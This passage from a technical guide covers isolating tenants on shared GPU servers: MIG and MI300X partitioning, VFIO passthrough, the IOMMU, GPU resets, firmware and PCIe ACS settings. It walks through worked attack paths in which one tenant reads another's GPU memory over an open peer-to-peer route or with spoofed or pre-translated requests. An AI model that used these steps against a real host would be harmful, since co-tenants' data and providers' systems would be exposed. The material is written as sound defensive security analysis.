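MIG also leaves containers dependent on one host driver. Each container needs the device files for its own instance and the driver's general device files, such as the one for GPU 7 as a whole. Virtual machines still share the Virtual GPU Manager. From driver R570 onward, NVIDIA supports P2P transfers between instances on the same GPU, so the provider has to manage that route too.

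### AMD's MI300X

AMD divides its MI300X along the boundaries between the chips inside it. AMD's *GPU partitioning* describes a package with eight compute chips, each with its own L2 cache. The compute chips sit in pairs on four base chips, each of which connects its pair to two of the eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. By default, the compute chips work together as one GPU. In a mode called CPX, each becomes a separate logical GPU, so a server with eight MI300Xs appears to have 64 GPUs.

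A second setting, NPS, determines how the GPU spreads data over the memory stacks. In NPS1, the GPU spreads every partition's data over all eight stacks. In NPS4, each compute chip uses the two stacks on its own base chip. AMD supports CPX with NPS4 on the MI300X, but two logical GPUs still share each pair of stacks. AMD's interface also defines a mode with one stack for each compute chip, but the MI300X does not support it.

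According to AMD, a compute chip can use its base chip's full bandwidth of about 1 TB/s when no other compute chip on that base chip is active. This implies that two tenants on the same base chip compete for bandwidth when both are busy, whereas two NVIDIA GPU instances would not.

AMD's claims about isolation are also more limited than NVIDIA's. AMD says that workloads can share a partitioned GPU "in isolation", but also that the partitions share memory, power and PCIe bandwidth and "are not independent cards". *GPU Partitioning*, AMD's guide for virtual machines, explains that the NPS mode affects how many stacks a compute unit can access. In it, AMD presents these modes as ways to change the "logical view of the device" for programmers who want more performance, rather than as a security barrier, and does not promise separate memory controllers for each partition. For tenants in containers,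 it is safer to assume that CPX separates their compute units and L2 caches, while page tables separate their data in DRAM.

The provider assigns partitions to containers much as it does with MIG. Each partition has its own device file, and a cgroup can block access to the others, but every container also uses a common file that leads to the same driver. AMD notes that its environment variables for choosing a GPU affect only its runtime software, whereas cgroup rules work in the kernel. Only the first partition on each GPU can report the whole device's power use. If the provider lets the tenant of that partition see those readings, the tenant may learn when its neighbours are busy.

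Repartitioning an AMD GPU is more disruptive than changing MIG instances. An administrator can replace one idle MIG instance while the others keep running, and the instances can have different sizes. AMD's partitioning mode applies to the whole GPU, divides it equally, and can be changed only when every partition is idle. Changing the memory mode also requires reloading the driver, which reconfigures all the linked GPUs at once.

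Virtual machines on the MI300X use SR-IOV. The standard setup has one virtual function covering the whole GPU, so only one tenant uses each GPU. AMD also lists eight virtual functions per GPU, one for each compute chip, but marks this option as a preview. A guest cannot change the partition settings, and the hypervisor hides the host's actual mode from the guest for security reasons.

AMD's Radeon PRO V710 time-slices the whole GPU among up to 12 virtual functions. AMD describes this as logical isolation on shared execution units, which is closer to NVIDIA's time-sliced vGPU than to MIG.

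## Passthrough: giving a virtual machine a whole GPU

Tenants A, B and C on the example server rent whole GPUs, so the provider does not need to divide any GPU between them. It assigns GPUs 0 to 3 to A's virtual machine, GPUs 4 and 5 to B's and GPU 6 to C's. Each guest then controls its own GPUs directly, an arrangement called passthrough. The tenants' GPU data sits on separate chips, and the guests lose little speed because the hypervisor does not relay their commands. However, each tenant controls a device that can read and write host memory.

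### Why the processor's page tables are not enough

A guest operating system manages what looks like ordinary physical memory, but its addresses are valid only inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor keeps an extra set of page tables for each guest, which the CPU uses to convert guest addresses to host addresses. Even the guest's kernel can reach only the host memory that the hypervisor has mapped in those tables.

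GPU 6 does not use those tables. When C's driver puts a copy command in the GPU's queue, the GPU sends a DMA request over PCIe with whatever address the command contains. No CPU instruction performs the access, so the CPU cannot check it. Without another safeguard, C could copy B's host memory into GPU 6 and read it there, or overwrite part of the hypervisor and take control of the server. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* ranks DMA as by far the most security-critical thing a device can do.

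An honest guest would cause damage too. C's driver knows only guest addresses, and the same numbers in host memory may belong to anyone.

The provider also has to keep other guests' CPU code away from GPU 6. A GPU presents its control registers and memory to the host as address ranges, defined by its Base Address Registers (BARs). The hypervisor maps GPU 6's ranges into C's virtual machine only, so the CPU's page tables prevent B's programs from using them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the host keeps its own access to these ranges. Ordinary passthrough therefore protects C from other tenants but not from the provider.

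### One DMA request through the IOMMU

The IOMMU translates addresses for devices, much as the extra page tables do for the CPU. Many early IOMMUs only translated addresses, to help devices that could not reach all of memory, and manufacturers added isolation later.

The addresses in this example are invented. Suppose that B and C each have 16 GB of host memory, divided into 4 KB pages, and that both guests have a buffer at guest address 0x40002010. Each hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so the last three digits give the position within a page, and the rest, 0x40002, is the page number. The PCIe identity (bus, device and function numbers) of GPU 4 is 41:00.0, and that of GPU 6 is 61:00.0.

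C wants GPU 6 to write some results to its buffer:

1. C's driver puts a copy command in GPU 6's queue, with 0x40002010 as the destination.
2. GPU 6 sends a write request over PCIe. The request carries that address and the GPU's identity, 61:00.0.
3. The root complex passes the request to the IOMMU, which uses the identity to find C's translation table.
4. The IOMMU looks up page 0x40002 in C's table and finds host page 0x9C4410, with permission to write.
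5. It adds the last three digits of the original address, and the write goes to host address 0x9C4410010.

If GPU 4 sends a request with the same address, the IOMMU uses B's table and gets a different result:

| Sender | Address in the request | Entry in the tenant's table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 4 (B) | 0x40002010 | 0x40002 → 0x7A3F07 | Host address 0x7A3F07010 |
| GPU 6 (C) | 0x40002010 | 0x40002 → 0x9C4410 | Host address 0x9C4410010 |
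| GPU 6 (C) | 0x7A3F07010 | None | Fault |

In the last row, C has the host address of B's buffer and uses it to try to read the buffer. The IOMMU treats this number as a guest address. It lies about 30.6 GB into the address space, beyond C's 16 GB, so C's table has no entry for it. The IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault to the host. If C had 64 GB, the lookup might succeed, but it would lead to one of C's own pages. C can't reach B's memory with any address, because only the host can edit C's table.

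This protection works only if the IOMMU can tell devices apart. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* gives the example of older PCI devices behind a bridge, which all appear under the bridge's identity and so cannot have separate tables. The IOMMU also checks only the requests that reach it, and a PCIe switch may send a request straight to another device unless the switch's ACS settings prevent this. For both reasons, Linux assigns devices in IOMMU groups, the smallest sets it can isolate.

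### How Linux hands over the GPU

On Linux, the VFIO framework gives a program direct control of a device while the IOMMU limits the device's DMA. To the host, a virtual machine with a passthrough GPU is an ordinary program that happens to drive a device. The handover of GPU 6 goes as follows:

1. The administrator detaches the GPU from any driver on the host and attaches it to vfio-pci, a driver that holds it for a guest.
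2. VFIO checks the GPU's IOMMU group. If a host driver still controls another device in the group, VFIO refuses to continue.
3. The program that runs C's virtual machine describes C's memory to VFIO. For each block, it gives the block's location in its own memory, the address the GPU will use for it, and the length. The host kernel enters these translations in the IOMMU's table.
4. The program maps the GPU's registers and memory into the virtual machine and connects its interrupts.
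5. VFIO resets the GPU and the guest starts. C then installs NVIDIA's graphics driver in the guest, as NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through* instructs.

The host needs no GPU driver. In its guide to confidential computing, NVIDIA tells administrators not to install one, because a host driver that takes control of the GPU makes it unavailable to guests.

Linux is gradually replacing part of this interface with IOMMUFD, which lets a program open a single device rather than a group. The program must claim control of the device's DMA before using the device. The kernel still allows only one owner per IOMMU group, so two tenants cannot divide a group between them.

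VFIO can also run without an IOMMU, through the enable_unsafe_noiommu_mode setting. This mode is meant for trusted programs on machines that lack an IOMMU. A provider that used it for tenants would give each of them access to all of the host's memory.

Passthrough also makes a virtual machine harder to move or resize, because the GPU may write to any of the guest's pages at any moment. On Windows servers, Microsoft's *Plan for deploying devices by using Discrete Device Assignment* rules out live migration, saving and restoring the machine, and resizing its memory while it runs.

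### Interrupts

A device uses an interrupt to signal the CPU, for example when a copy has finished. Williamson (2015) explained in *Problem with passthrough and unsafe interrupts* that a device on a standard PC sends an interrupt by making a DMA write to a special range of addresses. Early versions of Intel's IOMMU did not protect that range, so a guest could make its device write there and imitate interrupts from other devices.

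Matousek (2011), in *CVE-2011-1898 virt*, recorded that a guest with a passthrough device could use false interrupts to inject traps, which are signals that make the CPU stop and run special code, and so gain control of the host. The guest could do this even if the IOMMU confined all the device's ordinary reads and writes to the guest's memory.

Interrupt remapping closes this gap. The host keeps a table of the interrupts each device may send, and the IOMMU checks every interrupt write against it. A 2011 patch by Williamson proposed that KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, refuse passthrough by default on machines without interrupt remapping. Administrators could override the refusal with an option whose name includes "unsafe". A provider with hostile tenants should leave any such option off.

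### When the GPU changes tenant

Suppose tenant C leaves and the provider assigns GPU 6 to a new customer, F. The IOMMU needs only a new table, but the provider also has to clear C's data, including the weights, from the GPU's DRAM before F's virtual machine starts.

VFIO resets devices between guests partly to prevent such leaks, according to Helgaas (2021), who maintains Linux's PCI code. Linux can use a function-level reset, a power-management reset, a reset of the whole bus or a method specific to the device, and a file called reset_method lists the ones that each device supports.

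Manufacturers vary in how much detail they give about the effects of these resets. Texas Instruments covers conventional PCIe resets and AMD's *Function Level Reset* (2025) covers function-level resets, both for chips other than GPUs. NVIDIA supplies a file that controls how Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor resets NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe the H100 in confidential computing mode.

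| Reset | Scope | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PCIe reset | A whole device | Returns port states, internal state machines and configuration registers to their defaults |
| Function-level reset | One function, or a physical function with all its virtual functions | Resets the resources that belong to the function |
| NVIDIA's reset for Hyper-V | A whole GPU, when the virtual machine reboots | Leaves the GPU in a "clean state" |
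| Reset of an H100 in confidential computing mode | A whole GPU | Scrubs the GPU's memory and resets the device |

Only the last row includes a clear promise about GPU memory. SEC2, a dedicated processor on the H100, manages the scrubbing. Encryption keys and the tenant's data may remain in memory until the scrubbing finishes. NVIDIA's "clean state" may include the same clearing, but the company explains the phrase mainly in terms of reliability, such as avoiding a driver that fails to start after a reboot. A provider that runs GPUs in ordinary mode should not assume that a successful reset has erased 80 GB of DRAM. It can test this by filling the memory with a known pattern, resetting the GPU and reading the memory back, or it can overwrite the memory between tenants.

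Resets can also fail. Helgaas was responding to a patch for an AMD cryptographic chip that advertised function-level reset but stopped working when Linux used it. The patch would have made Linux skip the reset. Alex Williamson, who had written the KVM patch, replied that the chip probably had no other reset method, in which case the next guest would have received the device as the last one left it. Helgaas declined to accept the patch without evidence that this was safe. He also asked whether Linux tracked if a device had been reset since its last guest, which suggests that a provider should keep its own record of resets.

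CloudRift, which rents out GPUs, had a similar problem with NVIDIA's RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000. Tom's Hardware reports that when a virtual machine shut down, the host sent a function-level reset and waited more than a minute, but the GPU never responded. Only switching the entire server off and on restored it. CloudRift's H100s and B200s did not have the fault. A GPU that stops responding cannot leak data to the next tenant, but on a server like the one in the example, the restart would interrupt the other tenants' work.

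AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns that resetting one GPU can interrupt others connected to it through XGMI, AMD's counterpart to NVLink. A provider that puts several tenants on a server with these links may be unable to clean one GPU without disrupting tenants on the others.

### Firmware that survives a reset

A GPU keeps some firmware and settings in storage that survives resets and power loss. If C could install altered firmware on GPU 6, that firmware might later copy F's data or help C's next attack.

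Passthrough gives the guest every capability of a device, including firmware updates, so Microsoft advises using it only with trusted tenants. For untrusted tenants, it tells administrators to ask the device's manufacturer for a mitigation driver, which runs on the host. NVIDIA's file for Hyper-V may partly serve this purpose, but NVIDIA describes it as controlling resets, not as blocking firmware updates.

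On the H100, the main defence is secure boot. The GPU checks that NVIDIA has signed each piece of firmware before running it, so C cannot simply write a malicious version. Gu and colleagues note that firmware with a valid signature may still have flaws, or NVIDIA may have since withdrawn it. An attacker might therefore try to install an old, genuine version with a known vulnerability.

Attestation can reveal such a change. The GPU produces a signed report of its identity, firmware versions and security settings, and a tenant using confidential computing can check it before sending any data. A provider can make a similar check each time a GPU passes from one tenant to another, and reinstall the firmware if anything is wrong.

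### Virtual machines and containers compared

The provider could instead have put A, B and C in containers and let each one use only its own GPUs. Their GPU memory would still be on separate chips, but the amount of software that has to be free of flaws would be different.

Suppose B finds a bug in the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver that lets an ordinary program write to kernel memory. If B has a container, that kernel belongs to the host, so B can use the bug to take control of the host and all eight GPUs, including the one with C's weights. In a virtual machine, the same bug gives B control of B's own guest kernel, which B already had. To reach C, B would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, VFIO, the IOMMU or the GPU.

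| Component | Containers | Virtual machines with passthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | All tenants call the host's kernel directly | Each tenant has its own |
| GPU driver | All tenants use the host's driver | Each tenant has its own |
| Container software and cgroup rules | A flaw may let a tenant out | Other tenants do not depend on them |
| Hypervisor and VFIO | Not needed | A flaw may expose other tenants |
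| IOMMU | The host driver controls DMA; the IOMMU is an extra safeguard | Essential, because tenants control DMA |
| GPU hardware and firmware | Tenants reach them through the host's driver | Tenants reach them directly |

Containers do better in the last two rows because the host's driver filters what a tenant can send to the GPU. Passthrough removes that filter and relies more on the hardware. Passthrough is still usually the better choice when tenants are hostile, because a general-purpose kernel and a GPU driver accept many kinds of requests, while the IOMMU performs one narrow check on each DMA request.

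A hypervisor can also be much smaller than a full operating system. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes one with no networking, general-purpose file system or device drivers, so attackers cannot exploit a flawed driver in it. AWS has since gone further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it wrote in the programming language Rust and verified with formal methods (mathematical proofs about the code).

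AMD lists containers, cgroups and passthrough together as suitable ways to limit access to its GPUs. AMD is discussing how to keep one team's faulty job away from another team's GPU, and grouping the three makes sense for that purpose, but they don't protect equally well against an attacker. A provider can also combine them by giving each customer a virtual machine to run containers in, so that a container escape leads only to the customer's own guest.

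### What cloud providers document

The largest cloud providers mostly rent GPUs through virtual machines. Google Cloud's *About GPU instances* states that most GPU workloads use passthrough, which gives the customer's virtual machine direct control of the GPU and its memory. Google allows one user at a time per GPU or virtual GPU (vGPU). It offers fractions of a GPU, as vGPUs, only on its G4 machines. AWS assigns GPUs to virtual machines through its Nitro Hypervisor.

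Microsoft gives a virtual machine whole GPUs or part of one, depending on the type of work. According to Microsoft's *ND H100 v5-series*, a single virtual machine for large AI jobs has eight H100s. For lighter work, Microsoft rents as little as one sixth of an A10. It divides the A10 with SR-IOV and describes the partitioned GPU as having a "hardware-backed security boundary".

Some customers get a server without a hypervisor, which is called bare metal. Google Cloud rents its A4X Max machines only as bare metal. No other customer shares the server, but no hypervisor stops the customer from altering firmware that the next customer would inherit. AWS uses a separate security chip to block firmware changes from the server's CPUs. AWS's description of this protection covers the firmware on the main board and on its own cards, but does not mention the GPUs' firmware.

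Neither Google's page nor AWS's explains how the company clears GPU memory between customers. Tenants with sensitive models should ask their provider, and they can overwrite their own data before giving up a GPU.

A customer who rents all eight GPUs also avoids sharing the connections between them. Customers who rent one, two or four may share PCIe switches and the NVLink network with other customers, and a request can travel over these from one GPU to another without passing through the IOMMU.

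## Peer-to-peer transfers over PCIe and why they must be blocked between tenants

In a peer-to-peer (P2P) transfer, one device reads or writes another device's memory without a copy through host memory. Tenant B has good reason to want such transfers because its model runs across GPUs 4 and 5, which have to exchange results after every training step. Without P2P, GPU 4 has to write the results to host memory for GPU 5 to read.

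Most AI software is written on the assumption that P2P works. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* explains that NCCL, the company's library for communication between GPUs, uses P2P by preference whenever two GPUs can access each other's memory, typically over NVLink but also over PCIe. Other devices also use P2P. The Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support* describes a storage server whose network card writes incoming data directly into a buffer on a drive.

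The same mechanism could let B copy tenant C's weights out of GPU 6.

### How a request reaches a GPU

Other devices can reach a GPU through the PCIe address ranges in its Base Address Registers. A device can have up to six of these registers, according to *ACAI* (2023), a design for protecting accelerators on Arm processors. The size of a range must be a power of two, so the smallest range that can cover all 80 GB of an H100's memory is 128 GB.

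Suppose GPUs 4 to 7 are behind one PCIe switch, and the host has assigned their memory the following address ranges. The addresses are invented, and the underscores are for readability.

| GPU | Tenant | First address | Last address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | 0x400_0000_0000 | 0x41F_FFFF_FFFF |
| 5 | B | 0x420_0000_0000 | 0x43F_FFFF_FFFF |
| 6 | C | 0x440_0000_0000 | 0x45F_FFFF_FFFF |
| 7 | D and E | 0x460_0000_0000 | 0x47F_FFFF_FFFF |

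The switch has one upstream port, which leads towards the CPU, and one downstream port for each GPU. It stores the address range behind each downstream port. When GPU 4 sends a request, the switch compares its address with those ranges. If the address belongs to another GPU on the switch, the switch can send the request straight down to that GPU. Any other request goes up to the root complex.

Some servers have a different layout. NVIDIA's *ATS and ACS configuration* lists the devices in a server with eight H200 GPUs, where each GPU has its own branch of the PCIe tree, shared with a network card and storage hardware. On that server, the nearest device from which a tenant could misuse a direct route to the GPU is a network card, which matters if the provider assigns the card and the GPU to different tenants.

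### The argument for blocking

The case for blocking P2P between tenants rests on four premises:

1. A tenant with a passthrough GPU chooses the addresses in its DMA requests, because it controls the guest's driver.
2. The IOMMU checks a request only if the request reaches it, and it sits at the root complex, above the switch.
3. A switch may deliver a request to another device before the request gets that far.
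4. The receiving GPU answers requests for addresses in its range, whichever device sent them.

If all four hold, B can read and write C's GPU memory, even though the IOMMU is on and its tables are correct.

Of these premises, the provider can realistically change only the third. A set of PCIe controls called Access Control Services (ACS) can make a switch send P2P requests up to the root complex instead of directly to another device. Changing the first premise would require the provider to inspect every command that a guest sends to its GPU, which passthrough is designed to avoid. The second follows from where manufacturers put the IOMMU, and the fourth from how PCIe devices normally work.

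A tenant can also cause harm by accident. Red Hat gives the example of a network card that writes to an address in its guest's memory, where that address happens to match the physical address of a disk controller belonging to the host. The switch routes the write by address alone, so it may send the guest's data to the disk controller.

### One request with the direct route open, then closed

Suppose C's weights begin 4 GB into GPU 6's memory and the GPU presents its memory in order. Four gigabytes is 0x1_0000_0000, so the weights begin at PCIe address 0x441_0000_0000. With the direct route open, B can read them as follows:

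1. B's modified driver tells GPU 4 to copy data from 0x441_0000_0000, as though that were an address in host memory.
2. GPU 4 sends a read request with that address and its own identity, 41:00.0.
3. The switch finds the address in GPU 6's range and sends the request down to GPU 6.
4. GPU 6 subtracts the start of its range, reads its memory at the 4 GB point and returns the data.
5. The switch uses the identity in the request to route the reply back to GPU 4.

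The request never reaches the IOMMU, so the host has no fault to record. B could also send a write and alter the weights, or target GPU 6's control registers.

B can't see the host's address for GPU 6 from inside its virtual machine, but it can search for it. A range has to start at a multiple of its own size, so on a server with 46-bit physical addresses, a 128 GB range has only 2<sup>46</sup> ÷ 2<sup>37</sup> = 512 possible positions. Most wrong guesses reach the IOMMU and cause faults there, so a provider that watches for faults might notice the search.

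Now the provider turns on request redirection at the switch's downstream ports. The first two steps are the same, but in step 3 the switch sends the request up to the root complex. The IOMMU looks in B's table, which covers B's 16 GB of host memory and B's own GPUs. It finds no entry for 0x441_0000_0000 and blocks the request.

B can still use P2P between GPUs 4 and 5. When one virtual machine has several passthrough devices, VFIO enters each device's memory in that machine's IOMMU table. Suppose B's guest sees GPU 5's memory at 0x80_0000_0000. The outcomes are then:

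| Request from GPU 4 | Direct route open | Direct route closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0x4000_2010, B's buffer in host memory | IOMMU translates it; reaches the buffer | The same |
| 0x81_0000_0000, memory on GPU 5 as B's guest sees it | IOMMU translates it to 0x421_0000_0000; reaches GPU 5 | The same |
| 0x441_0000_0000, C's weights on GPU 6 | Switch delivers it to GPU 6 | IOMMU finds no entry and blocks it |

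The case in the middle row requires a root complex that can send a request back down the port it came from. PCIe does not define how a root complex forwards some kinds of P2P request. By default, the Linux kernel sets up such transfers for its own drivers only if the hardware is on a list of models known to work.

*Linux iommu issue with peer-to-peer dma transfers between NVidia GTX 1080s* (Kasoumis, 2017) describes blocked transfers on a desktop computer with two GPUs and the IOMMU on. When Kasoumis ran NVIDIA's P2P test, the log showed thousands of faults for writes to a single address, and the display driver crashed. Although there was no attacker, the IOMMU blocked the writes just as it would have blocked B's, apparently because NVIDIA's driver had used an address that it had never registered with the IOMMU.

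### Why the GPU's page tables are not enough

GPU 4 and GPU 6 both have page tables. GPU 4's can't stop B's request because B's driver fills them in, so B can create an entry that points to 0x441_0000_0000 and labels it as host memory.

A tenant who does not control the driver may still change such entries, as in the *GPUBreach* experiments. When Lin and colleagues pointed the entries at host memory, the IOMMU limited the GPU to the memory the driver had mapped for it.

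The page tables of C's programs on GPU 6 do not protect C either, because they translate only requests from C's own compute units. A GPU may also have a table that translates addresses within its PCIe range, and C's driver could leave parts of that range unmapped. But C's CPU code uses the same range to reach the GPU, so if the direct route is open, B can also reach whatever C's driver maps there.

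### The ACS controls

ACS has seven controls, each with its own bit in a register on a switch port or other device. The last two columns show which controls Linux requires before it treats devices as isolated, and which ones NVIDIA recommends on virtual machine hosts whose network cards use Address Translation Services (ATS). ATS lets a device translate its addresses in advance.

| Bit | Control | Effect when on | Linux requires it | NVIDIA's setting with ATS |
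|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source validation | Rejects requests with an identity that does not belong behind the port | Yes | On |
| 1 | Translation blocking | Rejects requests marked as already translated | No | Off |
| 2 | P2P request redirect | Sends P2P requests up towards the root complex | Yes | On |
| 3 | P2P completion redirect | Does the same for replies to P2P requests | Yes | On |
| 4 | Upstream forwarding | Keeps redirected traffic moving up, even if its target is below the same port | Yes | On |
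| 5 | P2P egress control | Lets the administrator choose which other ports a port may send P2P requests to | No | Off |
| 6 | Direct translated P2P | Lets already translated requests take the direct route | No | On |

With bits 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 on, the register's value is 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 64 = 93, or 5D in hexadecimal. NVIDIA's setup script writes this value to every device with ACS. The script has to run after each restart because the hardware does not keep the settings. In NVIDIA's sample output, a Broadcom switch supports six of the seven controls, and all six are off.

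Source validation stops a device from using another device's identity to make the IOMMU choose the wrong table. *ACAI* points out that a PCIe device can put any identity it likes in a request. If GPU 4 sent a request as 61:00.0, the identity of GPU 6, the IOMMU would use C's table and B would gain access to C's host memory. With source validation on, GPU 4's port rejects the request because bus 61 is not behind that port. Ordinary GPU commands probably wouldn't let B change the identity GPU 4 sends, but altered firmware might.

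Every port needs these settings, including those in front of GPUs that seem to need no protection. Gunthorpe (2025), in *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS*, stresses that ACS controls only the traffic going from a port to other devices. If the provider configures GPU 6's port correctly but forgets GPU 4's, GPU 4 can still reach GPU 6 directly, even though GPU 6 can't reach GPU 4.

GPUs on different switches depend less on ACS. A request from GPU 0 to GPU 6 must pass through a root port, and Linux has historically assumed that root ports send all such traffic through the IOMMU.

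### How Linux forms IOMMU groups

Linux reads the ACS settings to decide which devices it can safely assign to different tenants. For each device, it follows the path up to the root complex and checks the four required controls. If a switch lacks them, every device below that switch should go into one IOMMU group.

On the example server, a switch without ACS would put GPUs 4 to 7 in the same group. VFIO allows one owner per group, so the provider could rent all four GPUs to one customer but could not give GPU 4 to B and GPU 6 to C.

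Cloud providers want each GPU in its own IOMMU group. In the proposed Linux patch *Require preserved devices are in immutable singleton IOMMU groups*, Matlack (2026) assumes that cloud hosts have the required ACS features enabled. Gunthorpe replied that groups with several devices did not fully work the last time developers tried them with virtual machines.

The groups also depend on what the kernel's developers know about the hardware. Some devices have no ACS but cannot send requests between their own parts, so Linux can treat those parts as isolated once the manufacturer confirms that they are. A reader of *iommu groups inside and out* (2014), a guide to VFIO, had two similar Dell servers with the same kind of network card. Red Hat's Linux put the card's two ports in separate groups, while Ubuntu put them in the same group, because Red Hat had checked with Intel that the ports were isolated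 and had added this to its kernel.

#### When the groups are wrong

A provider can't ensure that B's and C's GPUs are isolated just by checking that they are in different groups. Linux assigns the groups based on the information it has about the hardware, and the groups themselves don't block anything. In 2025 Gunthorpe, an engineer at NVIDIA, showed that Linux could put devices in different groups even when they could reach each other.

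Gunthorpe's *Compute iommu_groups properly for PCIe switches* gives the example of a switch with two devices below it and ACS off on both downstream ports. Either device can reach the other, so they belong in one group, but Linux put them in separate groups. Gunthorpe attributes the error to the search, which went upwards from each device and its port and never checked whether a neighbouring port could send requests across. Linux made the same mistake when only one of the two ports had ACS on.

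Gunthorpe called this "a serious failure for the VFIO security model". VFIO would have let a provider assign the two devices to different tenants with the direct route open. Linux normally turns ACS on at boot when it has an IOMMU driver, so most hosts would have been safe. The hosts at risk were those where an administrator had turned ACS off. Gunthorpe suggested that the error had gone unnoticed because people rarely use the kernel options that turn it off.

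His patches check each section of the PCIe tree as a whole. When Linux finds a section where devices can reach each other, it puts everything below that section in one group. On an NVIDIA Grace machine with five switches from two manufacturers, the groups grew as he expected. Passthrough will stop working for some users after such a fix, because their devices were never isolated. They can turn ACS back on where they need it with the kernel option config_acs, which sets each of the seven ACS bits for chosen devices.

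A provider should not assume that its kernel has this fix. Gunthorpe's series replaces the old name for the required controls, but Matlack's patch of April 2026 still uses it, so Linux had apparently not adopted the series by then.

A second problem in 2026 had the opposite effect. *iommu/of* (2025) describes systems on which Linux was turning on ACS for every port except the first root port it found. A patch that changed when Linux turns on ACS reached several stable versions of the kernel, and a user then reported that some of his machines had gone from about 90 IOMMU groups to about 60. A storage controller meant for a virtual machine shared a group with the server's boot drive, so the virtual machine would not start. Sadhasivam (2026), in *Enable ACS only after configuring IOMMU for OF platforms*, replied that developers had already submitted a reversal. The failure was disruptive but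 safe, because VFIO refused to assign a device that might not be isolated.

Groups can also become out of date. NVIDIA's instructions for single-tenant machines include a script that turns ACS off by writing directly to the hardware. If an administrator runs it on a host with virtual machines, the direct route opens immediately, but Linux does not update the groups it formed earlier. A provider should therefore check the ACS registers as well as the list of groups, after each boot and before each new tenant.

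#### The ACS override patch

People who want to assign devices from one group to different virtual machines sometimes install the ACS override patch. It adds an option that makes Linux treat chosen devices as if they had ACS. This makes the groups smaller without changing the hardware.

Developers left the patch out of standard Linux because it is "potentially unsafe", Alex Williamson explained in a message quoted by Yaegashi (2016) in *fitlet I211 PCI passthrough*. According to Red Hat's *IOMMU Strategies and Use Cases*, a gap in isolation may be very hard to trigger and even harder to identify as the cause of a fault, so the patch may be unsafe even though its users often report that everything works.

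This is less of a concern on a home computer, because an honest guest will seldom use an address that matches another device. But a hostile tenant can pick a matching address on purpose, so a cloud provider should never use the patch between tenants. Moving a card to another slot may safely produce a smaller group, and a manufacturer may be able to confirm that its device is isolated.

### The cost of redirection

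Redirected traffic has to leave the switch, go through the root complex and come back. Each H100 has a PCIe link of about 63 GB/s in each direction. If the switch's upstream link has the same speed and GPUs 4 to 7 all send data to each other at once, redirection leaves each GPU a quarter of that link's bandwidth, or about 16 GB/s. With the direct route open, GPU pairs can use the full speed of their own links.

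NVIDIA warns that redirection can cause "a significant performance reduction or even a hang", so it tells operators of bare-metal systems to turn off ACS on PCIe switches. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives similar advice. This is reasonable when one organisation uses the whole server and trusts all its own programs, because the direct route then connects only that organisation's GPUs.

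Turning ACS off would be a serious mistake on the example server. NVIDIA states that virtual machines need ACS and that turning it off is "not an option" there. B and C have no legitimate P2P traffic between them, so the only legitimate transfers that redirection slows are those within one tenant, such as between B's GPU and B's network card. On servers with NVLink, GPUs can exchange most of their data without using PCIe, and ACS has no effect on that traffic.

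### Address Translation Services

ATS can restore much of the lost speed in virtual machines. Suppose B also has a network card on the same switch, and the card needs to write to GPU 5:

1. The card asks the IOMMU to translate the guest address 0x81_0000_0000.
2. The IOMMU looks in B's table and returns the host address, 0x421_0000_0000.
3. The card keeps the answer in a small cache of its own.
4. It sends its writes to 0x421_0000_0000 and marks them as translated.
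5. The switch, with direct translated P2P on, sends the marked writes straight to GPU 5. It still redirects unmarked requests to the IOMMU.

Both the switch and the card must support this. In a 2017 reply to Kasoumis, Williamson wrote that NVIDIA's devices did not support ATS and that few people had explored direct translated P2P. NVIDIA now recommends using the two together for its network cards, although ATS is off by default.

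The weakness is in the fourth step, where nothing examines a marked request again because the IOMMU has already done its check. Westerberg warns in *iommu/vt-d*, a change to Linux's driver for Intel's IOMMU, that a device can bypass the IOMMU completely by marking its requests as translated. If B could make its card mark a request for address 0x441_0000_0000 as translated, the switch would deliver it to C's GPU even with every setting as NVIDIA recommends. A marked request for host memory would get through too.

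B's software normally can't do this, because the card's hardware and firmware control the marking. The provider therefore has to trust the card's manufacturer and make sure tenants can't replace the firmware. Westerberg's change turns ATS off for any device that Linux considers untrusted, but that label mainly applies to devices on external ports, so a provider can't rely on it for cards inside a server. For a device it doesn't trust, the provider should leave ATS off and turn on translation blocking at the port.

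Linux developers were still debating the default for ATS in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Allow ATS to be always on for certain ATS-capable devices*, explains that some NVIDIA GPUs need ATS on even when the IOMMU does not translate their ordinary requests. In an earlier discussion, Tian (2026), in *Allow ATS to be always on for CXL.cache capable devices*, passed on a colleague's concern that the kernel would turn ATS on "blindly" when an administrator might put security first. Gunthorpe added in May that ATS has to be off whenever the IOMMU is supposed to block a device entirely. *add vfio-pci ATS control property* proposes a setting in QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines on Linux, to control whether a guest sees ATS on a passthrough device.

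### MIG and the boundary between tenants

Tenant B's GPUs should be able to exchange data with each other but not with tenant C's. Transfers therefore need to be blocked between tenants, but drivers and hardware usually have rules about devices. NVIDIA's rules for MIG illustrate this difference.

Early versions of NVIDIA's MIG guide ruled out all P2P between GPUs, over PCIe or NVLink. A reply in *A100 MIG inter-instance communication*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that the restriction also applied to two instances on the same GPU. It applied even when one tenant rented both instances and so needed no protection between them.

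Driver R570 lifted this restriction for instances on the same GPU. NVIDIA still does not support P2P between instances on different GPUs, or between an instance and an undivided GPU. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* repeats the limit for instances on different GPUs and recommends whole GPUs for training that needs P2P between GPUs.

The new rule is more useful, but it doesn't follow the boundary between tenants either. D and E each have an instance on GPU 7, so the driver now supports P2P between their instances. The provider has to keep them apart by giving each tenant access only to its own instance.

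CUDA's inter-process communication (IPC) has a separate rule:

| Pair | P2P | CUDA IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Two compute instances in one GPU instance | Not needed, because they share the same memory | Supported |
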